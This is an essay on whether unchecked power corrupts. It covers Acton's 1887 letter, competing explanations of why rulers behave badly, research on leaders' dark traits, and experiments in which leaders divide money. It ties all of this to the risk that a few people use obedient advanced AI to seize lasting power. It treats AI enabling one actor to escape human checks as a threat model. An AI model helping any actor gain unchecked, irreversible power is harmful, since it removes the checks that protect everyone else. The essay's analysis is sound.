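# Does unchecked power corrupt? The evidence and what it implies for control of advanced AI

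## The claim that power corrupts and why it bears on control of advanced AI

According to the claim that power corrupts, people who gain power over others become worse because they have it. The worry is very old. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and authoritarianism, traces the problem of checking power from Plato and Aristotle to Locke and Madison. The worry now applies to advanced artificial intelligence, because a few companies and governments are competing to build systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. One of them might pull so far ahead that nobody else could stop it, and even if it meant well at first, its good intentions might not last.

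Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so might be among the people holding such a lead, raised a broader version of the question, about whole societies, in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in an essay that humanity would soon receive "almost unimaginable power", and that he doubted whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it. The narrower question of what happens to the people at the top is older, and the most famous sentence about it comes from a dispute over a book review.

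### Acton's letter to Creighton

In February 1887 Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman and professor of church history at Cambridge, published two more volumes of his history of the papacy. He invited Lord Acton, a Liberal and a Roman Catholic, to review them in the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. Acton disliked the volumes, and the two men argued about them in the letters that make up the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

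Acton's main complaint was about the Inquisition. He read Creighton as describing the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton answered that the popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and had put to death, where they could, people who resisted it. Their underlying disagreement was over how historians should judge people in authority. Creighton wanted historians to make allowances for them, but Acton, writing from Cannes on 5 April 1887, refused to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. He thought any presumption should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, because the historian's judgment has to make up for the fact that no court tried them. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

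In context, Acton's sentence is mostly a rule about the burden of proof. He supports it with the cases of Elizabeth I, who, if what he had heard was true, asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III, who ordered his Scottish minister to wipe out a clan. He adds a long list of rulers and religious reformers he thought wicked. He does not compare them with people who had no power, or with how they themselves behaved before they had it, so the list cannot show that power corrupted them.

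Acton also wrote that power "tends to" corrupt, a qualifier the popular version drops. He applied it only to ordinary power, allowing no exceptions for absolute power, and gave no separate argument for the difference. In the next line he wrote that great men are almost always bad, "even when they exercise influence and not authority", and that holding office corrupts them further. He was therefore claiming both that power damages people and that the people who rise were already bad.

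Few people quote Creighton's reply of 9 April, though it may be the more useful letter. He conceded that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men", but he explained this differently. He thought that a person who does wrong for an institution feels it less than one who does wrong for private gain, and that the popes he studied were men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by their office. He also thought that rulers generally could not sink below a certain point with impunity, but that limit holds only while somebody is able to punish them. He wondered, too, whether the tolerance of his own day was a real virtue or just the result of a balance between parties, none of them strong enough to persecute the rest.

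Neither Creighton nor Acton treated good intentions as a protection against wrongdoing. Creighton thought a clear and definite ideal of society was dangerous to those who held it, and gave the medieval Church and its Inquisition as his example. In a set of maxims for historians that accompanies the letters, Acton judged killing for religious motives morally worse than killing for private ones, and traced religious killing to *pars melior nostri*, the better part of us.

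### Power, checks and corruption

Power here is the means and discretion to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. A prison governor has a good deal of power over prisoners, while a film star has very little over fans. Power is unchecked when nobody else can review it, block it or take it away. A prime minister with a large majority is powerful, but courts can review what she does and voters can remove her. Anthropic proposes a similar test of accountability in its published "constitution" for how its Claude models should behave, and names elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight as the checks to look for. Checks come in degrees, and most so-called absolute rulers were almost, but not completely, unchecked.

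Corruption here means a decline in how far a power holder serves others or keeps shared moral norms, whether or not bribes are involved. Power did not corrupt a ruler who was just as cruel before he took the throne, however badly his subjects suffered. Bad rule can therefore have other explanations: worse people may seek power in the first place, power may let people act on traits they always had, and threats or bad information may push anybody in charge towards harm.

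Writers on AI sometimes use the phrase more loosely. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes "Power corrupts" among its reasons for concern, but its reasoning is about incentives. Once secure in power, people who began with good intentions would have no incentive to keep promoting everybody else's interests, and would face no repercussions for breaking their promises when those interests became inconvenient. This could happen without any change in their character. The distinction matters for prediction. If missing incentives are the problem, restoring checks should restore good behaviour, but a ruler whose values have changed may no longer want the checks back.

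### Why AI might let a few people rule alone

The power at issue depends on AI that goes well beyond current systems. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from chemistry to political strategy. Amodei describes something close to this in his essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when he asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027.

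A real country of geniuses would quarrel with its government, and some of its people would leave. Intent-aligned AI would do neither, because it does what its operator wants. Building it would be a great engineering success compared with building AI that pursues its own goals, but it would carry out its operator's intentions whether they were good or bad. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on the risk that a small group uses AI to take over a state, notes that developers could align AI to one person or a few people instead of to the good of society.

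A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that no rival or coalition could stop its holder. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines that fuller term as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A state with nuclear missiles, for example, can ruin a rival and still be unable to govern it.

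Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out policy and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall or change sides. AI that did their work and answered to one person would remove that chance to resist, and the ruler could eventually do without even the allies who helped at the start. Anthropic makes the same argument about its own technology, calling the need for many people's cooperation a "natural check" that advanced AI could remove. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads an organization that large has to persuade many people that what it does is at least acceptable.

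Such a concentration of power would also be hard to undo. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their force because ordinary people would have no labour to withhold. AI could also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died.

How likely any of this is remains in dispute. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may hit a low ceiling at skills such as persuasion. Using AI to speed up AI research may produce only a modest gain, which would let rivals keep up. Commercial competition could put strong systems in many hands, and the people who have power now, including voters and journalists, would fight to keep it. Forecasts are a weak guide. In the survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance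 for all human occupations only by 2116, and these answers are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours still counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Even if that judgment goes too far, it is worth asking how the holder of a decisive advantage would behave.

### The argument for trusting one actor

There are reasons to want a single winner. 80,000 Hours, which on balance opposes concentration, sets out several of them. A developer without competitors would feel no pressure to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would fall away, and if one actor held all the dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse them to make biological weapons. Its reply is that regulation and international coordination could manage these dangers too. Anyone who finds the case for a single winner attractive, however, still has to explain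 why that winner deserves the trust, and the explanation needs four premises:

1. The actor's intentions are good now.
2. Those intentions survive gaining power.
3. They survive long tenure, meaning years or decades of holding power.
4. They lead to good outcomes.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each combine into a large doubt about the whole. One can estimate the chance that all four hold by giving each a rough probability and multiplying. But a false premise would not guarantee disaster. A ruler who had grown selfish might still leave everyone materially well off if AI made wealth so abundant that generosity cost almost nothing.

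Outsiders cannot inspect an actor's intentions, and anyone can claim good ones. Better evidence comes from the actor's conduct, especially whether they have kept promises that turned out to require sacrifice, and from what is known about the kind of people who win contests for power. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power have other bad traits, but it also says that someone might take power reluctantly, to prevent a reckless race. However, someone who had seized power for worse reasons would give the same explanation.

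Testing whether people's intentions survive gaining power requires comparing the same people with and without it, or similar people who differ only in whether they have it. Psychologists can do this in a laboratory by randomly giving some volunteers power over others, which rules out the possibility that worse people sought the role. However, the stakes are small and the power soon ends. Elected officials whose checks weaken while they are in office face real temptations for longer, but they are still subject to some checks from courts, colleagues and newspapers.

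Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce long periods in power, so the evidence has to come from monarchs and dictators who ruled for decades, and from revolutionary movements that took power on behalf of others and promised to hand it over later. The power in these cases is the closest in scale to what AI might confer. These cases are also the hardest to interpret, because rulers who last that long are an unusual group, and because fear of rivals and years of flattery affected them at the same time as power did.

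Good intentions can fail to produce good outcomes even when the other three premises hold. Creighton saw this in the popes he studied: "what they did was not always what they tried to do". Evidence on this step would come from rulers who meant well and how their subjects fared. But part of the dispute is philosophical, because if having a say is valuable in itself, evidence that subjects prospered cannot settle it. 80,000 Hours argues that life under a benevolent dictator might still be much worse than it could have been, because most people would have no say and a narrow set of values would shape the future. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

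All of this evidence is indirect, because no one has ever held the kind of power in question. Every ruler on record needed other people to obey, had some reason to fear losing power, and died. It is unclear which way to correct for those differences. If the need for cooperation restrained past rulers, their record makes unchecked power look safer than it would be with obedient AI. If fear drove much of their cruelty, the record makes it look more dangerous, and some writers even argue that secure power would improve the person who held it. Whether a finding from a laboratory, a parliament or a palace applies therefore depends on whether it resulted from the need for helpers, the fear of losing power or the short lifespan that a ruler with advanced AI might escape.

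## Four reasons powerful people may behave badly

When Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power in Turkey, many people abroad saw him as a reformer. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) credits him with abolishing the death penalty, strengthening freedom of speech and trying to end the conflict with the country's Kurdish minority. After corruption allegations began to circulate in 2013, he imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals, and censored the media.

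A decade in office may have made Erdoğan worse. Or he may have been ruthless from the start and risen partly because of it. Perhaps he had long wanted to silence his critics and only later became strong enough to do it. Or the mass protests of 2013 and the attempted coup of 2016 might have frightened any government into repression. His career fits all four explanations, as do the careers of many other rulers, so biographies alone rarely show whether power corrupts.

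### What each explanation predicts

Change is the hypothesis that holding power itself worsens a person's values or reduces their attention to other people, and that neither would have declined if they had stayed in an ordinary job.

The selection hypothesis is that worse people are more likely to seek and win power, and that power does not change their character. A manager who cheated ten employees may go on to cheat ten million citizens, doing far more harm without becoming any more dishonest.

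According to the disclosure hypothesis, power lets people act on traits they already had, because they no longer need to please a boss, an ally or a voter. The argument from 80,000 Hours that secure rulers would have no incentive to keep their promises belongs mostly under this hypothesis, since it assumes the rulers were self-interested before they gained power.

Circumstance is the hypothesis that threats, incentives and bad information push any power holder toward harmful acts. Scientific American describes a dispute over whether circumstance explains the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. The Pentagon blamed a few "bad apples", while the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, testifying in defence of the guard Ivan Frederick, blamed a "bad barrel" that had spoiled good people. The magazine objects that nobody forced Frederick to do what he did. That is a fair point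 about his guilt, but the hypothesis requires only that the situation made abuse much more likely.

These explanations can all be true at once, even of the same person. They differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | If a lottery chose the rulers | If vetting screened the candidates | The same person before and after gaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Rulers would still get worse in office | Little effect, because the decline comes later | Worse afterwards, perhaps increasingly so |
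| Selection | Rulers would be no worse than the public | Large effect, if the tests work | The same character, with more means to do harm |
| Disclosure | Rulers would show whatever traits the public hides | Works only if the tests detect traits that people have not yet acted on | Behaviour shifts in the direction of the person's earlier wishes |
| Circumstance | Rulers would behave as badly as people who fought for the job | Little effect | Behaviour follows threats and incentives, and improves when they ease |

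Choosing rulers by lottery is the cleanest test of selection. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that rulers chosen at random or by heredity are just as likely to be malevolent as the general population. This is more convincing for lotteries than for heredity, because an heir grows up in a palace and may have changed before taking power.

Change and disclosure are much harder to tell apart, since both predict that a person will behave worse after gaining power. Timing helps a little. If power gradually changes people, their behavior should get worse over the years, and the bad behavior should not disappear as soon as they leave office. A person who was only waiting for the chance should misbehave soon after the restraints are removed and stop when the restraints return. But some changes may be quick, and from outside, a new trait looks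 the same as an old one that nobody could have detected.

### The ring of Gyges and Robert Caro

Plato's *Republic* contains an early and clear case for disclosure. Glaucon, arguing with Socrates about why anybody should be just, tells of a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground, and the shepherd climbs down, finds a corpse wearing a gold ring and takes the ring. He discovers that turning it makes him invisible. He arranges to join the messengers going to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. The ring is usually called the ring of Gyges.

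Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased, and he concludes that people are just only because they are compelled to be. Including a just man addresses selection. The shepherd's case alone would prove little, because he had robbed a corpse before he knew what the ring could do. The shepherd also starts plotting as soon as he understands his advantage, which fits disclosure better than a slow decline. Circumstance explains little of his behavior, at least until he has a throne to defend.

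Glaucon only predicts how people would behave with the ring. Socrates later disputes the moral, arguing that a just person has reason to stay just even with the ring, because injustice damages the soul of whoever commits it. The ring also keeps the shepherd from being caught but doesn't make anyone obey him. An actor with a decisive advantage in AI would have both impunity and command over others.

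If Glaucon were right about everybody, vetting would be useless because there would be no decent candidates to find. The biographer Robert Caro, who has spent decades writing about US president Lyndon Johnson, holds the milder view that people differ in what they have been hiding. In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Robert Caro*, he said he had come to doubt that power always corrupts, but thought that it always "reveals". When leaders no longer need anybody, others can see how they always wanted to behave. In Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power*, he goes further and says that power "can cleanse".

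Johnson is a good example of Caro's view. According to Truthdig, Johnson blackmailed a girl into dropping out of a school election and stole a congressional race. He then took control of the Senate and oversaw the passage of the first civil rights legislation since the Civil War. In Caro's reading, Johnson had cared about others all along, and power finally let him act on it.

Caro's claim is hard to disprove, though, because whatever leaders do in power, a biographer can say afterwards that they always wanted to do it. To test it, somebody would have to write down a prediction beforehand, based on how the person treated people who could not retaliate. "Cleanse" also implies that power changes a person, if Caro means it literally. Johnson's circumstances had changed too, because a politician with national ambitions needs support that a Texas congressman can do without. Finally, Caro writes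 about people who fought their way to the top, so his books cannot show what power would reveal in somebody picked at random.

Leaders of AI companies and governments still depend on other people's cooperation. If Caro is right, their good conduct now is weak evidence of how they would behave if AI let them act without that cooperation.

### Do worse people win power?

The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Corruptible* (2021) that power attracts corruptible people, that they are often better at winning it, and that badly designed institutions let too many of them in. He accepts that power also changes people, but thinks much of what looks like its corrupting effect was there before they gained it.

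Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often want power intensely. By malevolence they mean high levels of four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (roughly, callousness and impulsiveness without guilt) and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed such traits. Political collapse helps malevolent people, because those reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage when there is no rule of law.

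Althaus and Baumann argue that ideology and instability don't fully explain these atrocities and that the dictator's personality mattered too. They point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. This is suggestive, but it is only a few cases, and other things had changed in the Soviet Union by then. They also concede that historians may see malevolence more readily in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in those who did good. A list of terrible dictators with terrible personalities also doesn't show how many people with similar personalities never got near power, or how many well-meaning rulers did terrible things.

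Studies of ordinary leaders avoid some of these problems because they measure traits with questionnaires and compare large numbers of people. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled the results of 92 samples in a meta-analysis. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being effective in the job, and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring and developing followers. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak and one of about 0.3 moderate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

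*Personality and leadership* (2002), an earlier meta-analysis of 73 samples, found that leadership had a correlation of 0.31 with extraversion and 0.08 with agreeableness, which covers warmth and cooperation. Being outgoing therefore seems to matter much more than being callous, and kindness is not much of a handicap. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence for the idea that psychopaths fill executive suites.

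But the weak average hides some differences. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms reported that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies got worse ratings as leaders. They concluded that organizations were failing to screen out such men at all. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis that linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people held but not to how their peers rated them as informal leaders. Perhaps these people impress those who choose leaders more than they impress their colleagues.

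The findings for other dark traits are mixed. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better or worse at leading, and that extraversion could explain their advantage. Groups may choose confident talkers, some of whom are narcissists. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, reports on a meta-analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé that covered 163 samples and more than half a million people. Machiavellians were no less likely than anyone else to hold leadership roles, although their subordinates described abuse and burnout. Such people can therefore be a problem even in an institution that does not favour them, if it fails to notice them.

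There is less evidence about politicians. According to *What is malevolence*, a follow-up to Althaus and Baumann's essay, candidates for German state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of general malevolence. That is a big gap for such a scale, but students are a poor comparison group because they differ from politicians in age and much else. The candidates' scores also come from only six questions, which they answered about themselves.

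Nearly all these studies measure people who already lead, so a high score could be a result of leading, which would make it evidence that power changes people. Althaus and Baumann note that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, so selection is probably the better explanation for most of the link. But stability among ordinary people is weak evidence about the effects of enormous power.

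The samples also consist mainly of ordinary leaders, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the very top. If it does, even a weak correlation would matter more there. Suppose psychopathic tendencies and success in gaining power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. The most psychopathic tenth of people would then be about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else to reach the top 1%, but about 2.5 times as likely to reach a position that only one person in a million holds. This calculation could easily overstate the effect, because Landay and Harms found signs that leaders do best with a middling level of psychopathic tendencies, and recklessness ruins many careers. Still, a weak correlation among middle managers is not a good reason to assume the effect is small among heads of state.

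### What vetting can and cannot fix

How much a society gains by vetting its leaders depends on which explanation is right, and the difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of people are exploiters, who would use power for themselves at everyone else's expense, and the rest are decent. All the numbers in this example are invented to make the comparison clear.

In two hypothetical countries, 10% of people are exploiters and the rest are decent. The first country fills its top posts by contest, and exploiters are four times as likely as decent people to win. With 90 decent people for every 10 exploiters, exploiters get 40 of every 130 posts, or 31%. Nobody there changes in office. The second country picks its rulers by lottery, so only 10% of them are exploiters at first. But 23% of the decent rulers become exploiters once they have power, which adds about 21 percentage points and brings the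 share to 31% as well.

Researchers cannot identify a country's system by counting its bad rulers, so they run experiments that assign power at random, and they study close elections, where luck largely decides who takes office.

If both countries vet candidates and the tests remove 80% of exploiters, 2 exploiters remain for every 90 decent people. In the contest country those 2 count as 8, and exploiters' share of posts falls from 31% to about 8%. In the lottery country about 2% of the rulers start out as exploiters, but 23% of the others still turn, so the share falls only to about 25%. If exploiters win contests and decent winners also turn, the same vetting reduces the share from 47% to 29%.

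It is also very optimistic to assume that tests would remove 80% of exploiters. If they caught only 20%, the share in the contest country would fall from 31% to just 26%. Althaus and Baumann warn that clever malevolent people can lie in the questionnaires and interviews on which most measures rely, and that the most dangerous ones have strong reasons to hide. Churchill thought that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself was right to trust Stalin. Sincere belief in a cause is no safeguard either. *What is malevolence* argues that Stalin probably had strong dark traits and yet repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

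Vetting could be better. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former associates, and compare serious vetting to the checks for a top-secret security clearance, which include interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. Marbut told Dolan that anonymous interviews with subordinates would be especially useful, because bosses and peers tend not to see how badly the worst Machiavellians treat the people below them. But Althaus and Baumann worry that governments might misuse such tests to brand opponents as psychopaths, and any test will wrongly exclude some decent people.

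Checks that continue after the appointment work differently, because they respond to what rulers do, whatever the reason. If courts, colleagues or voters caught and removed 80% of the rulers who behaved badly, about 6 in every 100 rulers would behave badly and escape removal in either country, not counting replacements who also turned out badly. The checks would also catch rulers whose hidden traits had come out. They would do less about circumstance, and if fear of losing office drives a ruler to repression, the threat of removal could make things worse. The better remedy for circumstance is to reduce the threats rulers face, for example by guaranteeing their safety if they step down, and to give them accurate information.

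Vetting potential AI leaders can help keep bad people out of power, but only continuing checks can deal with people whom power makes worse. Vetting is still worth doing, especially as a frantic race for AI could favour people who are willing to cut corners. But company founders get their role without being vetted, and voters choose presidents mostly for other reasons. Checks are difficult too, because they would have to be in place before anyone gained a decisive advantage, and whoever gained it would have to be unable to switch them off afterwards.

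## Laboratory experiments on power and selfishness

Psychologists have been giving power to randomly chosen volunteers for more than fifty years, so the volunteers' behavior can't be explained by the kind of people who seek or win power. Several of the famous experiments are weak evidence, and the most informative ones, in which leaders divide real money, are much less well known.

### Managers and prison guards

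In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers in a simulated job. Half of the managers could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker, while the other half could only use words. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, reports that the managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32 (16%) relied on persuasion. The other managers relied on persuasion every time because they had no other means.

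Managers with sanctions rated their workers lower than managers without them did, and the more often a manager tried to influence a worker, the less the manager valued the worker. Managers without sanctions were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79% of managers without sanctions were interested, compared with 35% of those with them.

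This is partly reasonable, since a manager who has just offered a raise has good reason to think the raise worked. But people who get their way through pay and threats never find out who would have helped anyway, and Kipnis's managers seem to have concluded that few would. The experiment does not show that the managers became selfish, because they took nothing for themselves. It was also very small, with about 14 managers in each group, so 35% and 79% are roughly 5 and 11 people.

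MacLellan's version had seven managers, four of them with sanctions. His managers threatened punishment in only 2 of 28 messages, so he suggested that norms had changed since 1972. But all four managers with sanctions offered their workers a pay rise for better results, which was one of the powers he had given them. His figures therefore do not contradict Kipnis, and seven people would be too few to settle the matter in any case.

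Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment seemed to show something much darker. Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. By then guards were making prisoners do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and were refusing to let them use the toilet. For decades teachers cited the experiment as proof that an ordinary person in a powerful role will turn cruel.

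Thibault Le Texier published a damaging critique of the Stanford prison experiment in 2019, based on its archives. The experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, so the guards did not invent their regime by themselves. The guards also knew what result Zimbardo's team hoped for. Nobody had told them that they were subjects too, so some may have thought they were helping the staff by being harsh. In that case, their cruelty is better evidence of how people go along with an authority than of how having power affects them.

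In 2001 the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, and nobody instructed the guards to be harsh. The guards were uneasy about using their authority and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united and overthrew them after about six days. Prisoners and guards then tried to live as a commune, which soon faltered, and some of them were proposing a harsher regime when the researchers stopped the study. The men knew they were being filmed for television, which probably made the guards gentler. Neither this study nor Stanford can establish how guards usually behave, because each was run only once with a handful of guards. At most, we can conclude from the two studies that the role alone does not reliably make people cruel.

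### Experiments on the feeling of power

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed approach–inhibition theory, a general explanation of why power should affect behaviour. Powerful people have more money, help and freedom, and fewer people can punish them, so they pay attention to rewards and act on their impulses (approach). People with little power face more threats and depend on others, so they watch for danger, notice what other people want and hold themselves back (inhibition). In this theory, power weakens restraint on whatever impulses a person already has. It could make a greedy person act more greedily without changing their values, so the theory fits the view that power reveals character at least as well as the view that power changes it.

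Much of the research that followed did not give anybody power. Some studies used a recall task that Adam Galinsky and colleagues had introduced. In this task, one group spends a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, while others write about a time when someone had power over them or about an ordinary meeting the day before. Other studies labelled participants "managers" or "subordinates". Psychologists using such methods reported that power made people more likely to take another card at blackjack and worse at taking advice. In one well-known test, people drew a capital E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

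These methods are cheap, but participants can often guess their purpose. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, argue that both the recall task and the role labels contain cues about how the experimenter expects people to act. Someone who has just written about bossing a colleague around may act boldly because they think the study is about boldness. Remembering power may also not have the same effects as having it.

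Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested whether recalling an experience of power improves performance. Burgmer and Englich had reported that people who did the recall task performed much better at golf putting and darts, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.71 and 0.73. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Cusack and colleagues repeated the golf study twice, then tried a mirror-drawing task and a word search online. Across 603 participants, the effect was 0.09, and the margin of error included zero. Adding the two small original studies, with their large effects, raised the pooled effect to 0.19.

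In their first golf experiment, independent raters could easily tell the two sets of memories apart, scoring the power group's stories at 5.4 on an eight-point scale and the control group's at 1.3. But when participants rated how much in charge they had been in the remembered situation, the averages were 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5. The task changed what people wrote far more than how powerful they reported having been. The case for limiting power doesn't depend on golf performance, so the null result is a reason to doubt the method more than the claim that power corrupts.

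Attempts to replicate findings closer to morality have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten earlier findings in twenty university participant pools, included another experiment from the paper that reported the E-on-the-forehead result. In the original experiment, recalling having power made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view, but the replication found almost no difference.

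Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated an experiment that separated social power (influence over others) from personal power (freedom from the influence of others). Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel had found in 2009, with 113 participants, that the two had opposite effects on stereotyping and similar effects on readiness to act. With 295 participants, Mayiwar and Lai could not reproduce the effects on readiness to act. People who recalled social power did stereotype less than those who recalled personal power, but the difference was much smaller than in the original study, and neither group differed clearly from a control group.

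*Social and Personal Power*, a reply from the original team, disagreed. It argued that the new results largely supported the old ones and attributed the discrepancies to an unreliable measure of stereotyping and a change in the instructions. The distinction between social and personal power deserves a better test, because an unchecked ruler has both. If freedom from other people corrupts rulers, then removing the checks on a ruler matters more than how many people the ruler commands.

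A more serious doubt is that Stapel co-authored the 2009 study. His Dutch university suspended him in 2011 for inventing data, and investigators eventually found fraud in more than fifty of his papers. He also co-authored two other well-known papers on power and morality. One, with Lammers, reported that power changes whether people reason from rules or from outcomes. The other, with Lammers and Galinsky, reported that powerful people condemn cheating more while cheating more themselves. Stapel's co-authors collected the data for some of his joint papers, so his involvement does not prove that the results are false. Giurge and colleagues still cited the paper on rules and outcomes in 2019. But these findings deserve little weight until independent teams have replicated them.

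Many recall experiments also lack a neutral group. They compare people who remember having power with people who remember somebody having power over them, and a difference between the two could come entirely from the second group. For example, remembering a bad boss might make people cautious and attentive, while people who remember being the boss behave as they always do. In a 2018 review, Michael Schaerer and colleagues argued that psychologists had attributed effects to high power that were partly due to low power.

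### Dividing real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students full control over how much money other people in the room would take home, rather than asking them to recall or role-play having power. These leaders had more power when they had more followers or more ways to divide the money. The followers could do nothing in return.

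In their first study, the researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 students from a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four options, and made a single anonymous decision. The researchers called the first option the "default" and described the others only by their payoffs, in points worth about $5.60 per hundred. The leaders never saw the descriptive names used below for the other options.

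| Option | Leader receives | A single follower receives | Each of three followers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Compared with the default, the selfish option gives the leader 50 more points and the followers 60 fewer in total. The very selfish option gives the leader 150 more and the followers 180 fewer. Both therefore reduce the total payoff as well as redistributing it. Bendahan and colleagues counted either choice as corrupt.

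Even leaders in the weakest position, with one follower and three options, had a predicted probability of 0.39 of making a corrupt choice. The probability was 0.61 with three followers and three options, 0.59 with one follower and four options, and 0.78 with three followers and four options. These are large differences for a small change in power. When the researchers described three of the set-ups to 90 other students, the students rated the leader's power only about one point higher on a seven-point scale in the most powerful position than in the least.

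The second study ran for longer. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default option, 16% the generous one and 3.3% the selfish one. The researchers told everyone the result, so every leader knew what the others thought was right. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages of five rounds, with every hundred points worth $2. In the first stage, each leader had one follower and three options. The researchers randomly chose 72 leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and a fourth, very selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

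Among the leaders who gained power, the predicted probability of being selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and then to 0.39. Among the others it stayed at about 0.14. The leaders who gained power happened to be slightly more selfish beforehand, so the change within each group is a better measure of power's effect than the gap between the groups. Bendahan and colleagues still found a clear effect of power after controlling for each leader's starting point.

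They also checked whether leaders lived up to their own answers in the poll. Of the 67 leaders who gained power and had not endorsed the selfish option, 54 (81%) chose it at least once in the last two stages. Among comparable leaders who gained no power, 50 of 94 (53%) did. Power made hypocrisy much more common, but it was already common among leaders who gained none. They broke a standard they had just set even though they had only one follower, who could not object, and stood to gain only about a dollar each round.

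The researchers had measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty made no detectable difference to how much more selfish people became as they gained power. Bendahan and colleagues concluded that honesty does not shield leaders from corruption. That is a reasonable reading, though 72 leaders with extra power is a small sample for detecting such a difference. Honest leaders also remained somewhat less selfish than the others in the final stage. Screening for honesty would therefore have reduced selfish choices, but it would not have stopped leaders from becoming more selfish as they gained power.

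Testosterone mattered more to the decline. Power made leaders with both high and low testosterone more selfish, but the increase was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone in saliva rather than administering it, so something correlated with it could be responsible. They controlled for the leaders' sex, which was essential because the men had on average more than five times as much testosterone as the women.

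Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, found a similar pattern for attitudes. They told some participants that they would be the "Boss" of a group, instructing and judging the others and deciding how to share out the earnings, and told the rest that everyone would have equal control. While waiting for a group task that never took place, participants answered questions about narcissism and about how willing they would be to misuse power, for example by taking credit for a subordinate's ideas. Expecting to be the boss made participants with high testosterone feel more entitled and more willing to misuse power, but made no difference to those with low testosterone.

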